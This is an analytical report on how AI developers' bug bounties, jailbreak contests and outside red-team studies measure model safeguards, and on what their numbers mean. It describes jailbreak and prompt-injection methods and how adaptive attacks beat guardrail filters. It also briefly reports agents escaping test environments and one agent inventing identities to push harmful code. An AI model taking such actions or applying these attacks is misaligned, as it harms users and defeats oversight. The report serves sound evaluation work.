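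Rules about evidence can also exclude serious attacks. OpenAI's March programme accepts a prompt injection that hijacks a user's AI agent only if it works at least half the time. Companies need some rule like this. Google's staff, for example, sometimes can't tell whether a report is mistaken or describes a fault that appears once in a hundred tries. But an attack that works one time in ten has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts, and an attacker who hides it on a busy web page gets many more than seven.

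Some exclusions are hard for outsiders to check. Under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which cover an earlier bounty, Google pays nothing for problems it already knows about. A company shouldn't have to pay twice for the same flaw, but the researcher has only Google's word that it already knew.

OpenAI pays much more for the most serious software flaws than for jailbreaks. An exceptional critical flaw in its software could already earn up to $100,000, and in November 2026 the company added bonuses that can raise the total to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Its top advertised reward for a biology jailbreak is $50,000. A researcher with both sets of skills therefore has a financial reason to look for software flaws rather than test the safeguards. OpenAI also added a five-tier loyalty scheme, which may encourage regular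 contributors to stay on good terms with the company.

### What counts as a win

The bounties that do pay for jailbreaks set their own criteria for success. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got them with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, reduced the questions to five, all on biology, and dropped the $10,000 prize. It also required the prompt to work without triggering moderation.

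Comparing the two rounds can't show whether OpenAI's safeguards improved, because asking fewer questions makes the task easier and adding the moderation condition makes it harder. The April rules also gave less weight to attacks that needed a different prompt for each question. A real attacker could still use these attacks, but any reward for them was at OpenAI's discretion.

Only the first winner received the $25,000, so each entrant's expected payout was lower than the prize. If 50 equally skilled people had entered and one of them was certain to win, each would have expected $500 on average. Some would still take part out of curiosity or concern, but the expected payout wouldn't compensate most specialists for weeks of work. In July OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

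Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal biology jailbreak. In 2024 Anthropic offered at most $15,000. Rewards now vary with how detailed and accurate the jailbroken model's answers are, which gives people a reason to report partial successes. However, the scoring guide is internal, and Anthropic decides at its "sole criteria and discretion" whether the harmful information is substantial enough to earn a reward.

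When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July, it announced a programme through which security researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks for review. The programme is on HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies. Anthropic also drafted a severity scale that measures how much a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. In its example, a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find it. The same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

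This is a sensible way to decide how urgently to respond, but a poor measure of jailbreak resistance, because the safeguard fails in the same way in both cases. If rival models become better at hacking, ratings for jailbreaks of Fable 5 could fall even though its safeguards are no harder to break.

### Who gets in and what they attack

OpenAI asks applicants to its biology bounty for their name, affiliation and experience, and Anthropic also admits participants to its own bounty by application. Both companies have good reason to screen people before showing them a list of dangerous questions. People who are rejected or never apply can still report a universal biology jailbreak to Anthropic through a form described in its *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, but they have to find the jailbreak without the access that accepted participants get.

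The version tested also affects how useful the results are to customers. OpenAI's April round covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, an application for programmers. If participants failed to break it there, that would be weak evidence about the same model in ChatGPT, where the safeguards may differ. Anthropic gives participants free access to a copy of its most advanced live model and classifiers, which is much closer to what customers buy. In 2024 it instead offered early access to unreleased safeguards. That let it fix weaknesses before launch, but customers couldn't be sure the results applied to the finished product.

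### Who may publish

| Programme | Jailbreaks it accepts | Who can take part | What participants may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal, on biology | Accepted applicants | Nothing about their prompts, the outputs or their findings |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal, on biology | Accepted applicants | That the programme exists and that they took part |
| Anthropic's public bounty | None | The public | Flaws, once Anthropic confirms in writing |
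| Google's AI bounty | None | The public | Flaws, after reasonable notice |

Of these four programmes, only those that exclude jailbreaks let participants publish what they find. Google's policy is the most open. It asks for time to fix a flaw before it pays, but Brown and Jaycox summed up its position as "we buy bugs, not silence" and wrote that Google does not try to control which flaws researchers disclose. Anthropic's public bounty policy also supports publication in principle, but researchers may not tell anyone that a flaw exists until Anthropic confirms in writing, and the policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. Security researchers often set their own deadline, commonly 90 days, so that a vendor can't delay publication by fixing the problem slowly.

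The biology bounties are far stricter. OpenAI's April terms put all prompts, outputs, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement, and participants in its current programme must sign one too. Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing any jailbreak without its consent, even after it has fixed the flaw.

Both companies are right to keep a working biology jailbreak private until they have blocked it. Even a permanent ban on publishing the prompts, answers and questions could be justified, because a blocked jailbreak may still give attackers ideas or work on another company's model. But the agreements cover much more, so participants can't say that they spent 40 hours on the task and failed, or that they succeeded in an afternoon and then waited two months for a fix. Such statements would help buyers judge the company's claims without helping anyone make a weapon.

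Anthropic can publish whatever it likes. It could announce a round that nobody won and not mention a round with several winners, and the participants who knew about those wins would not be allowed to disclose them. Anthropic also keeps an indefinite right to use, share and publish everything participants submit. It can use the attacks to train better safeguards, which benefits everyone, but it may also publish a jailbreak that its inventor is not allowed to discuss.

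Anthropic has relaxed similar secrecy elsewhere. The companies that used its Mythos model to look for software flaws had agreed to confidentiality rules, which Anthropic said some of them had asked for. Anthropic changed the agreements as concern grew that warnings were staying within a small group of large firms. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that partners may now share what they find with other companies, governments, journalists and the public. The biology bounty does not give the same freedom to people who find flaws in Claude's own safeguards.

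### Contests at DEF CON and Gray Swan

Contests let in many more people. In August 2023 more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, a community of security and AI researchers, organised the event with two non-profit groups, and the White House supported it. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, supplied the models, and Scale AI built the testing platform. Scale AI also sold data to AI developers, so it again had overlapping roles, though that isn't evidence that anyone altered the results.

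Each participant had 50 minutes and worked from a set list of challenges, which allowed enough time to find easy failures but not to develop a difficult attack. The platform hid which company had made each model, so participants couldn't favour or target a brand or tell the public whose model they had broken. The organisers published their full report the following year, after the developers had had months to update their models.

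*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. They object that such events let the public test only systems that companies have already built and give it no say in those still in development. They also credit the events with teaching people how AI systems fail, which may be what these events do best when each participant has only 50 minutes.

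Gray Swan's Arena is a permanent version of the same idea. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the redesigned site opened on 20 October with the firm's largest competition so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, sponsored $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until early November. Beginners can practise between competitions and earn certificates, and Gray Swan may invite the best performers to join its client work.

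The contest tested AI agents only against prompt injection, so a model that did well in it could still give a user detailed help with a weapon. The sponsors may have chosen the problem that worries their customers most, since companies are letting agents browse the web and act for them. Gray Swan also requires a person to stay in charge of each agent under test, and anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent can lose the right to compete, now and in future. This supervision rule is a reasonable precaution after a year in which agents escaped from several test environments, but it probably makes the contest less informative about unattended attacks.

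Every model in Gray Swan's public Arena has its guardrails on. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for developers, sometimes with the guardrails off, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. The vetting makes sense because a model without guardrails could give dangerous answers to anyone who entered. But if buyers could compare how often the same attacks succeed on the same model with and without guardrails, they could see how much protection comes from the filters and how much from the model. Gray Swan could publish both success rates without publishing the attacks.

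The pool of testers may also be shrinking. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that a lawyer from Melbourne was the top performer on the original Arena, where the task was to trick a chatbot. Attacks on agents need far more technical preparation, and Fredrikson said fewer people are now both able and willing to attempt them. Falling success rates in contests could therefore partly reflect a shortage of skilled attackers.

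### Licences that forbid benchmarks

A vendor can also restrict testing through the licence that every customer accepts. Database companies have done this since the 1980s, when David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published speed tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle responded by forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. Other database companies copied the term, which became known as a DeWitt clause.

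DeWitt clauses ban careful tests along with careless ones. Vendors defend them by arguing that a rival can easily set up their product badly and publish the poor result, and NSS Labs' retraction of its CrowdStrike results suggests this concern is reasonable. But a vendor worried about bad methods could instead require testers to publish their settings, so that anyone could repeat the test.

In November 2021, Databricks announced a record on a standard database test and promoted a comparison by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center in which its system ran 2.7 times as fast as Snowflake's. Snowflake's founders published much better figures for their own product and accused Databricks of lacking integrity. That month Databricks also dropped the DeWitt clause from its terms and added a condition that competitors who tested its product had to let Databricks test theirs. Both companies were promoting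 themselves, but customers got two sets of figures and could ask why they differed.

Similar restrictions exist in security and AI. CrowdStrike's ban on "any competitive analysis", which came up in its lawsuit against NSS Labs, was effectively a DeWitt clause. Anthropic's biology bounty forbids participants to disclose information about the models they test. This restriction is much narrower than a licence term that binds every customer, because it applies only to people who choose to join, but it does cover the people Anthropic selected as good enough to test its safeguards.

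### Safe harbour and the Cathedral dispute

Anyone who attacks an AI system without the company's permission risks a lawsuit or a closed account. Companies can remove that risk with a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. In its public bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against such researchers, but it doesn't mention their accounts. A ban can also end a study, particularly if the researcher needs the newest model. Participants in the biology bounty face less risk because Anthropic gives them access specifically for red teaming, but they have to accept the secrecy terms to get it.

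Anthropic also decides, "in our sole determination", whether a researcher has acted in good faith. HackerOne offers companies a standard safe-harbour statement, which it calls the gold standard. HackerOne's data show that Anthropic's earlier disclosure programme, now closed, had adopted it. The setting is blank for the new bounty, which uses Anthropic's own wording. The blank may be an oversight, but a neutral standard would give researchers more certainty than one the company interprets alone.

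A dispute in October 2026 showed how much depends on that judgement. Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, tested Anthropic's systems with AI agents. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through business software from other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages about Anthropic's models. They did not jailbreak Claude, and Anthropic says they never reached customers' conversations, source code or the models themselves.

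Anthropic confirmed the intrusion, closed the access and told federal officials. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the bounty's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible.

The May policy is ambiguous on that point. Researchers must go no further than necessary to prove that a flaw exists, which implies that some access is acceptable. They must also avoid reading stored communications except by accident. A researcher who opens one internal message to prove that the flaw is real might follow the first rule and break the second. Strict limits on access are justified because they protect real people's messages and salary details. But Anthropic has the final say on whether a tester broke the rules and so loses the policy's protection, even though its own security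 is in question.

Cathedral had its own reasons to want an alarming result, because it sells security tools to the US government and companies. Investors have valued it at $1.4 billion and at least three federal agencies have hired it, according to Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026). The flaws it found were real, though it may have broken the rules. The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's draft report. He concluded that the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic pointed out that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before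 Cathedral reported it.

### Withholding a model before release

Governments can lose access too. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. The decision worried people in the British government and at the institute. Anthropic had previously given government researchers early versions of models and safeguards, along with internal data on how its classifiers behaved, and had changed its defences in response to their findings.

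Ticong gives no explanation from Anthropic. The model was available only to selected US organisations, but the institute had been able to test Mythos 5, which was restricted in the same way. The institute had also recently published the embarrassing result that AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, with Mythos 5 involved in 17 of those actions. One agent invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code, but a person rejected the code before it did any harm. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off Anthropic's cyber safeguards.

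The timing could suggest that Anthropic was avoiding a tester that had embarrassed it. A more innocent explanation is that Anthropic had accepted part of the blame and paused some outside cyber tests while it tightened security. But that pause would not be a reason to refuse every other kind of test, such as biology tests on a system with no internet access.

In July Anthropic had promised "designated government partners" more early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic can choose which governments qualify under that wording, so refusing the UK may not have broken the promise. The institute could still test Fable 5.1, the public version of the same underlying model, but only after it was on sale and customers were already using it. Its safeguards would also have blocked some of the requests needed to find out what the model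 could do without them.

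## What company-run trials measured and what their numbers mean

Four trials that developers ran or sponsored have detailed published results. In two, Anthropic paid people to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, safeguards that it trained from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. Gray Swan ran the other two, in which contestants attacked AI agents built on many developers' models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first contest, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the second.

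| Trial | Prize money | People and effort | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's closed bounty, 2024 | $95,000 from Anthropic | 183 active people, more than 3,000 hours | One jailbreak that got ten answers, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's | None |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | $55,000 from Anthropic | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One jailbreak that got eight detailed answers | One, plus a borderline case |
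| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | $171,800 from the UK institute and developers | Almost 2,000 people, 1.8 million attempts | An agent breaking the rules set for it | More than 62,000 successes, with all 22 models broken |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | $40,000 from the UK institute and developers | 464 people, 272,000 attempts | An agent taking a harmful action and, in most scenarios, hiding it from the user | 8,648 successes, with all 13 models broken |

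### Anthropic's trials of its classifiers

For the closed bounty, Anthropic picked 405 people from 800 applicants and explained how the system worked. A language model graded each answer against what Claude would write with no safeguards. Of the 113 reports participants submitted, nine contained at least half the detail on more than six of the ten questions. When Anthropic required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions. Some of the partial successes probably overstate the danger, because participants did best by exploiting the grader, for instance with very long answers that happened to mention the right terms.

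Anthropic was cautious in reporting "more than 3,000" hours in its headline, since that figure comes from the bottom of its range and its central estimate was 4,720. The estimate relies on self-reported hours, so it may still be too high.

One report did appear to contain all ten answers. Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how it had installed the classifier, which let through up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) after the classifier had flagged the text, and didn't count it as a universal jailbreak. That is fair if the question is whether the classifier can recognise dangerous text, but customers buy the whole system, and attackers can exploit a failure in any part of it.

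The tested prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have sold it. Anthropic then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. This version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but the bounty participants never attacked it. Vendors also keep adjusting strictness after launch. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

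In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days. The Decoder reported that on 9 February Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that someone had done so, but that no one had found a universal jailbreak. Four days later Anthropic confirmed that someone had found a universal jailbreak.

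The public challenge differed from the closed bounty in its questions, its open entry and probably the strictness of its classifiers. Participants could also check each answer with an automatic grader, whereas in the bounty they mostly got one round of feedback and one retry. Anthropic argued that a real attacker would have no such grader, and that in normal use it could have updated its defences during the week. Both points are reasonable and make the public challenge a harder test of the defences than the bounty, but they don't establish which change explains the different result.

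Four people got all eight answers, but Anthropic accepted only one jailbreak as clearly universal. It called another borderline because the participant who found it had to feed in parts of one answer and rework the technique for other questions. This distinction matters to anyone who wants to share a ready-made jailbreak, but a patient attacker who needs the answers only once could use several techniques. For a buyer worried about that attacker, the relevant count is all four.

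In January 2026 Anthropic published results for a newer generation of the classifiers. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody got full answers to all eight target questions, and the system refused only 0.05% of production traffic. The trial involved fewer hours than the one in 2024, but its result is more useful to a buyer because it applies to a system that a company could sell.

### Gray Swan's agent contests

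In the spring 2025 contest, participants attacked AI agents that had simulated tools in 44 scenarios, such as a medical clerk that must not reveal another patient's records. The UK institute was the main sponsor, and Gray Swan notes that institute staff reviewed every appeal against the automated judging. Every model failed in every type of scenario it faced. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

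The late 2025 contest tested only hidden attacks. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic had proposed the contest and advised on its design, and its models performed best. The design makes favouritism unlikely because participants saw only randomly assigned names for the models and, in most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. Sponsors may still have influenced which scenarios the contest included.

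Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off any filters that normally protect their models, so customers who use those filters may be safer than the reported rates suggest. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning in most models to compare them with models that lack it.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on "an external benchmark for prompt injection by Gray Swan". The benchmark is external in that Gray Swan built it, but Gray Swan builds such benchmarks from contest attacks. After the late 2025 contest, it gave each participating developer the attacks on that developer's own models. Training on those attacks should make a model safer, but it also makes a good score on similar attacks less informative.

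### What "none found" supports

If no attack succeeds in a trial and the attempts are independent, the result gives an upper bound on the attack success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound, about 3/n, is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. After 100,000 failed attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, so an attacker who automated a million similar attempts could expect up to 30 successes.

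Smaller trials support much weaker claims. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his AI assistant and trick it into revealing a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. That result is encouraging, but the upper bound on the success rate is still 1 in 2,000. At that rate, an assistant that received 100 such emails a day would leak its secret once every 20 days on average.

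Contest attempts are rarely independent. One person may send 500 variations on a single idea, and if the idea is bad, they will all fail. For a universal jailbreak, it makes more sense to count people than messages. None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's closed bounty succeeded, so the upper bound on the success rate is 3/183, or 1.6%, for similar people given similar time. In the public challenge, 1 of 339 participants succeeded, or 0.3%, which is well within that bound. If each participant in the closed bounty had had the same 0.3% chance, the bounty would have ended with no universal jailbreak about 58% of the time. Luck alone could therefore explain why only the public challenge produced a universal jailbreak, even if the safeguards were equally strong.

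The success rate can also jump during a trial. In Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, successes against several models began to rise faster at certain points, possibly because participants had discovered an effective attack and started reusing it. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models with little change, and four participants wrote all the attacks in four of those families. Without those four people, the results could have looked much more reassuring.

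The attackers a buyer fears may not resemble contestants. Anthropic selected people for its bounty partly on their ethical judgement, which is sensible but excludes criminals by design. A government or a criminal group could also spend months on one target. Contestants do have some advantages over real attackers. Gray Swan let them see the whole conversation before the attack and told them which action to trigger. Some of these differences make real attacks more likely to succeed than contest attacks and others make them less likely, so no formula can convert a contest result into a real-world rate.

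### What happens when attackers keep trying

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 4.7%, that chance is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

Gray Swan replayed successful attacks from its spring 2025 contest against 19 models. With one try per scenario, the models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten tries, most of them failed in nearly all. The formula can mislead, but it predicts much the same here, since a 20% rate per try rises to 89% after ten.

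However, the formula greatly overestimates the share of scenarios in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed in the late 2025 contest. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on it across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. With the same 0.5% chance of success on every attempt, the model would have failed at least once in about 80% of the scenarios. It failed in 13, or 35%. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, and contestants didn't spread their attempts evenly. An average rate hides this variation, so a buyer needs to see how many separate goals attackers reached after one, ten and 100 tries.

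The 35% and 0.5% figures are both accurate, but a vendor that wanted to reassure customers would quote 0.5%.

### Why success rates from different companies don't compare

xAI (2026) reported that user jailbreaks got its Grok 4.20 model to break the rules 1% or 2% of the time, depending on the version. A buyer who put this beside the 8.5% of requests that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra didn't refuse would conclude that Grok was several times safer, but each company chose its own requests, and OpenAI's were all about cyberattacks. xAI's results also vary widely from test to test. Grok went along with 30% of harmful tasks in a test of AI agents, and prompt injections succeeded 33% of the time in another.

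In June 2026 the news site VentureBeat compared the prompt-injection results of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that no two used the same measures, according to *Study Finds Four Major AI Labs Use Incompatible Prompt Injection Metrics*. Anthropic disclosed that attackers had hijacked its browser agent in 31% of test scenarios before its safeguards took effect. A company that publishes a hard test like this can look worse than a rival that publishes only an easy one.

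Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must describe comparable things, and the tests must measure those things accurately. All six work at Microsoft, which sells AI models, but most of their examples come from academic papers rather than rival products.

Attempt limits often break the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one paper in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one scored 31%. The new method counted as successful if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the older one got only one answer. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated harmful requests 50 times each, without any jailbreak, on a model set to give more varied answers. This succeeded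 on 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that another study had reported for its best jailbreak.

The choice of test requests can make a model look more dangerous than it is. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, but a model that answers the other nine still gets a bad score.

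Judges also make mistakes, and their error rates may differ between models. The measured success rate is the share of all attacks that succeed and are recognised as successes, plus the share that fail but are wrongly counted as successes. Suppose half of the attacks on each of two models really succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If it recognises 90% of successes against the first model but wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, it will report a rate of 60%. If it recognises 76% of successes against the second and wrongly counts 16% of failures, it will report 46%, making the second model look clearly safer even though both are equally easy to break.

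Even a single contest can produce several success rates. In Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, participants could try an attack many times before submitting it for judging, so the 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The contest also required the agent's final reply to hide the attack, which lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the rules for the final reply, so its published rate was 8.5%. The 16% figure is more relevant to a company that would suffer the same loss whether or not the agent admitted what it had done.

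Organisers can reduce this problem by releasing the data. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a prompt-injection challenge whose organisers published the code and all 208,095 unique attacks from 839 participants, so anyone can recount the results under different rules. Gray Swan released its test kit but only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on one open model and failed on the closed ones. It has a good safety reason to withhold the rest, but it could publish the number of attempts and successes for each model and scenario.

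### Schneier's objection to cracking contests

Security companies offered prizes to prove their products were safe long before AI companies did. Schneier (1998), in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, argued that an unclaimed prize doesn't show that a product is secure. He gave three reasons: the contests are generally unfair, nobody controls the analysis, and prizes are rarely good incentives.

Schneier's point about incentives still applies. He calculated that a $10,000 prize would pay for two weeks of a competent codebreaker's work at a conservative $125 an hour, which wasn't enough even to read through the code. Anthropic's closed bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour, excluding survey fees, and its public challenge paid about $15.

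In a mailing-list reply to Schneier, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reader added a fourth reason. Someone who breaks the product may keep quiet and use the attack after the product goes on sale. AI companies can partly guard against this because they log the conversations in their trials, but the logs won't include an idea that a participant saves for later.

Anthropic's closed bounty addressed some of Schneier's complaints by telling participants how the defences worked and paying them for partial success. Schneier objects to contests as proof of security, but they can still be a good way to find flaws.

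### What these trials do well

Company-run trials can use models and safeguards that outsiders don't have. Anthropic could grade jailbreaks against a version of Claude without safeguards, which it could hardly release to the public. Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest included several models that their developers had not yet released. The closed bounty also revealed the installation mistake before the classifiers went into a product, and a test of the classifier alone would not have revealed it.

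Developers can also run the same attacks on a product before and after a change, which avoids many of the problems with comparing companies. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate with its predecessor's on OpenAI's own tests is more informative than comparing it with any figure from xAI. OpenAI also retests each model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that old weaknesses haven't returned. When Gray Swan replayed its collection of late 2025 attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

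Such replays probably flatter the newer model, because nobody designed the attacks for it. They can also change the ranking of the older models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easily the weakest when contestants attacked it live, but two others did worse in the replay. New contests avoid this problem by collecting new attacks. Gray Swan has run several since late 2025, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, one of its sponsors. But Gray Swan planned new scenarios for each round, so a lower attack success rate could mean that the models had improved or that the scenarios were harder to exploit. To tell which, Gray Swan would have to let contestants attack the new models in some of the old scenarios.

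## What outside testers found when they checked vendors' claims

Some testers need only an ordinary account from the vendor. They choose their own attacks, try them on the product that customers use, and publish without asking the vendor. They avoid most of the limits on bounties and contests, but they still have to consider the interests of their employers, their funders or their own products.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

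In October 2025, 14 researchers reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) that they had broken 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The creators of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the researchers reached rates above 90% against most of the 12.

The results differed so much because the two sides tested differently. Many creators had replayed fixed lists of old attacks or run general-purpose attack software without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned their attacks for each defence and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. In one method, a language model writes a batch of attacks, software scores how close each one came to working, and the model rewrites the best ones until one works. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

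Spotlighting, for example, uses markers to help a model tell trusted text from untrusted. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of attacks, rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks beat Circuit Breakers, a training method that Gray Swan's founders helped develop, every time. Keeping a defence's design secret helped only a little. Attack software given no information about how a defence called MELON worked still beat it 76% of the time, compared with 95% for software given the design.

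Automated search succeeded in 69% of a smaller set of scenarios, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. A vendor that relies on an automated attacker could therefore miss weaknesses that a large group of people would find.

These conditions favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, so a buyer can't use their results to estimate how much skill or money an attack would take. They also warn against ranking the defences by these rates, because the benchmarks varied between defences. Most of the 12 were research methods rather than commercial products, and none was a safeguard that OpenAI or Anthropic had built for its own models.

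Nine of the 14 researchers worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so they had some reason to avoid embarrassing their employers. But six of the nine worked at Google DeepMind, and the team still broke Model Armor, a Google product. Two others, Sander Schulhoff and Michael Ilie, organised the human attacks. They came from HackAPrompt, which runs red-teaming contests and stands to gain from the paper's advice that developers keep using human testers. Schulhoff also helped to break Prompt Sandwiching, a defence for which the paper cites his own work.

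### Filters sold or given away as guardrails

Four of the 12 defences were guardrail filters. Adaptive attacks got past Model Armor, Meta's PromptGuard and a filter from the security firm Protect AI more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The attack software could see each filter's verdict and confidence score, which someone attacking a customer's system might not see. The human contestants still produced 123 successful prompt injections under the strictest setting.

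Many of the successful attacks looked like routine workplace instructions. A filter that blocked them would also block a lot of ordinary business text, so a vendor can't solve the problem just by making the filter stricter. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

This test didn't include Snowflake's and Databricks' filters or Gray Swan's Cygnal, so it can't show whether those companies' claims are true. It does show what evidence the companies would need. For example, Snowflake promises to block attacks that defenders have not seen before, and a fixed list of known attacks can't test that promise.

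A second study, by Su, Zheng, Diao and Li, tested whether guardrail models notice when someone gives an AI system a misleading moral rule and asks it to judge an action by that rule alone. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of the security company F5, reports that attacks got past Google's ShieldGemma 96.3% of the time and past a newer version of PromptGuard 88.6% of the time. A version of NVIDIA's Aegis let through only 16.6% of attacks, but it did so by marking 69.3% of the samples as needing caution. It could be tiresome to use if it treated ordinary messages the same way.

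F5 sells a rival guardrail product, so it benefits when readers learn that free filters fail. The test is also a little unfair to the filters because their makers designed them to catch dangerous content. F5 Labs acknowledges that standard safety categories don't cover moral judgements of this kind. The results matter most to companies that let an AI system decide refunds or moderate posts, because a planted rule could change those decisions.

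### What it costs to break a flagship model

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI tried to estimate the cost of jailbreaking. It started with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote them because developers tend to block exact copies of well-known attacks. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer.

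FAR.AI tested the combinations on 360 harmful goals, with 72 each for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical requests with little innocent use, and the rest stated their harmful purpose openly. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the goals in any one area. That threshold is lower than the one in Anthropic's closed bounty, which required answers to all ten questions, but it covers many more questions.

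Running every combination on every goal would have cost too much, so the testers first tried each combination on eight goals in each area. Only those that worked on at least half were tried on 24 more, and those that again worked on at least half were then tried on all 72.

The team found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the random combinations, 63 worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's combinations worked far more often, on Grok in 385 of 500 cases (77%) and on Gemini in 231 (46%). FAR.AI estimates that an attacker with its tools would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok by random search and $278 for Gemini. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, finding one for Grok in the cyber area alone would cost $24.

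For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using the same method would probably need to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak of this kind, if one exists. That figure is a statistical lower bound, not the price of a successful attack. By the same arithmetic as for the contests, 1,000 random attempts that all fail are consistent with a true success rate of up to 3 in 1,000. Among 100 million combinations, up to 300,000 could therefore work.

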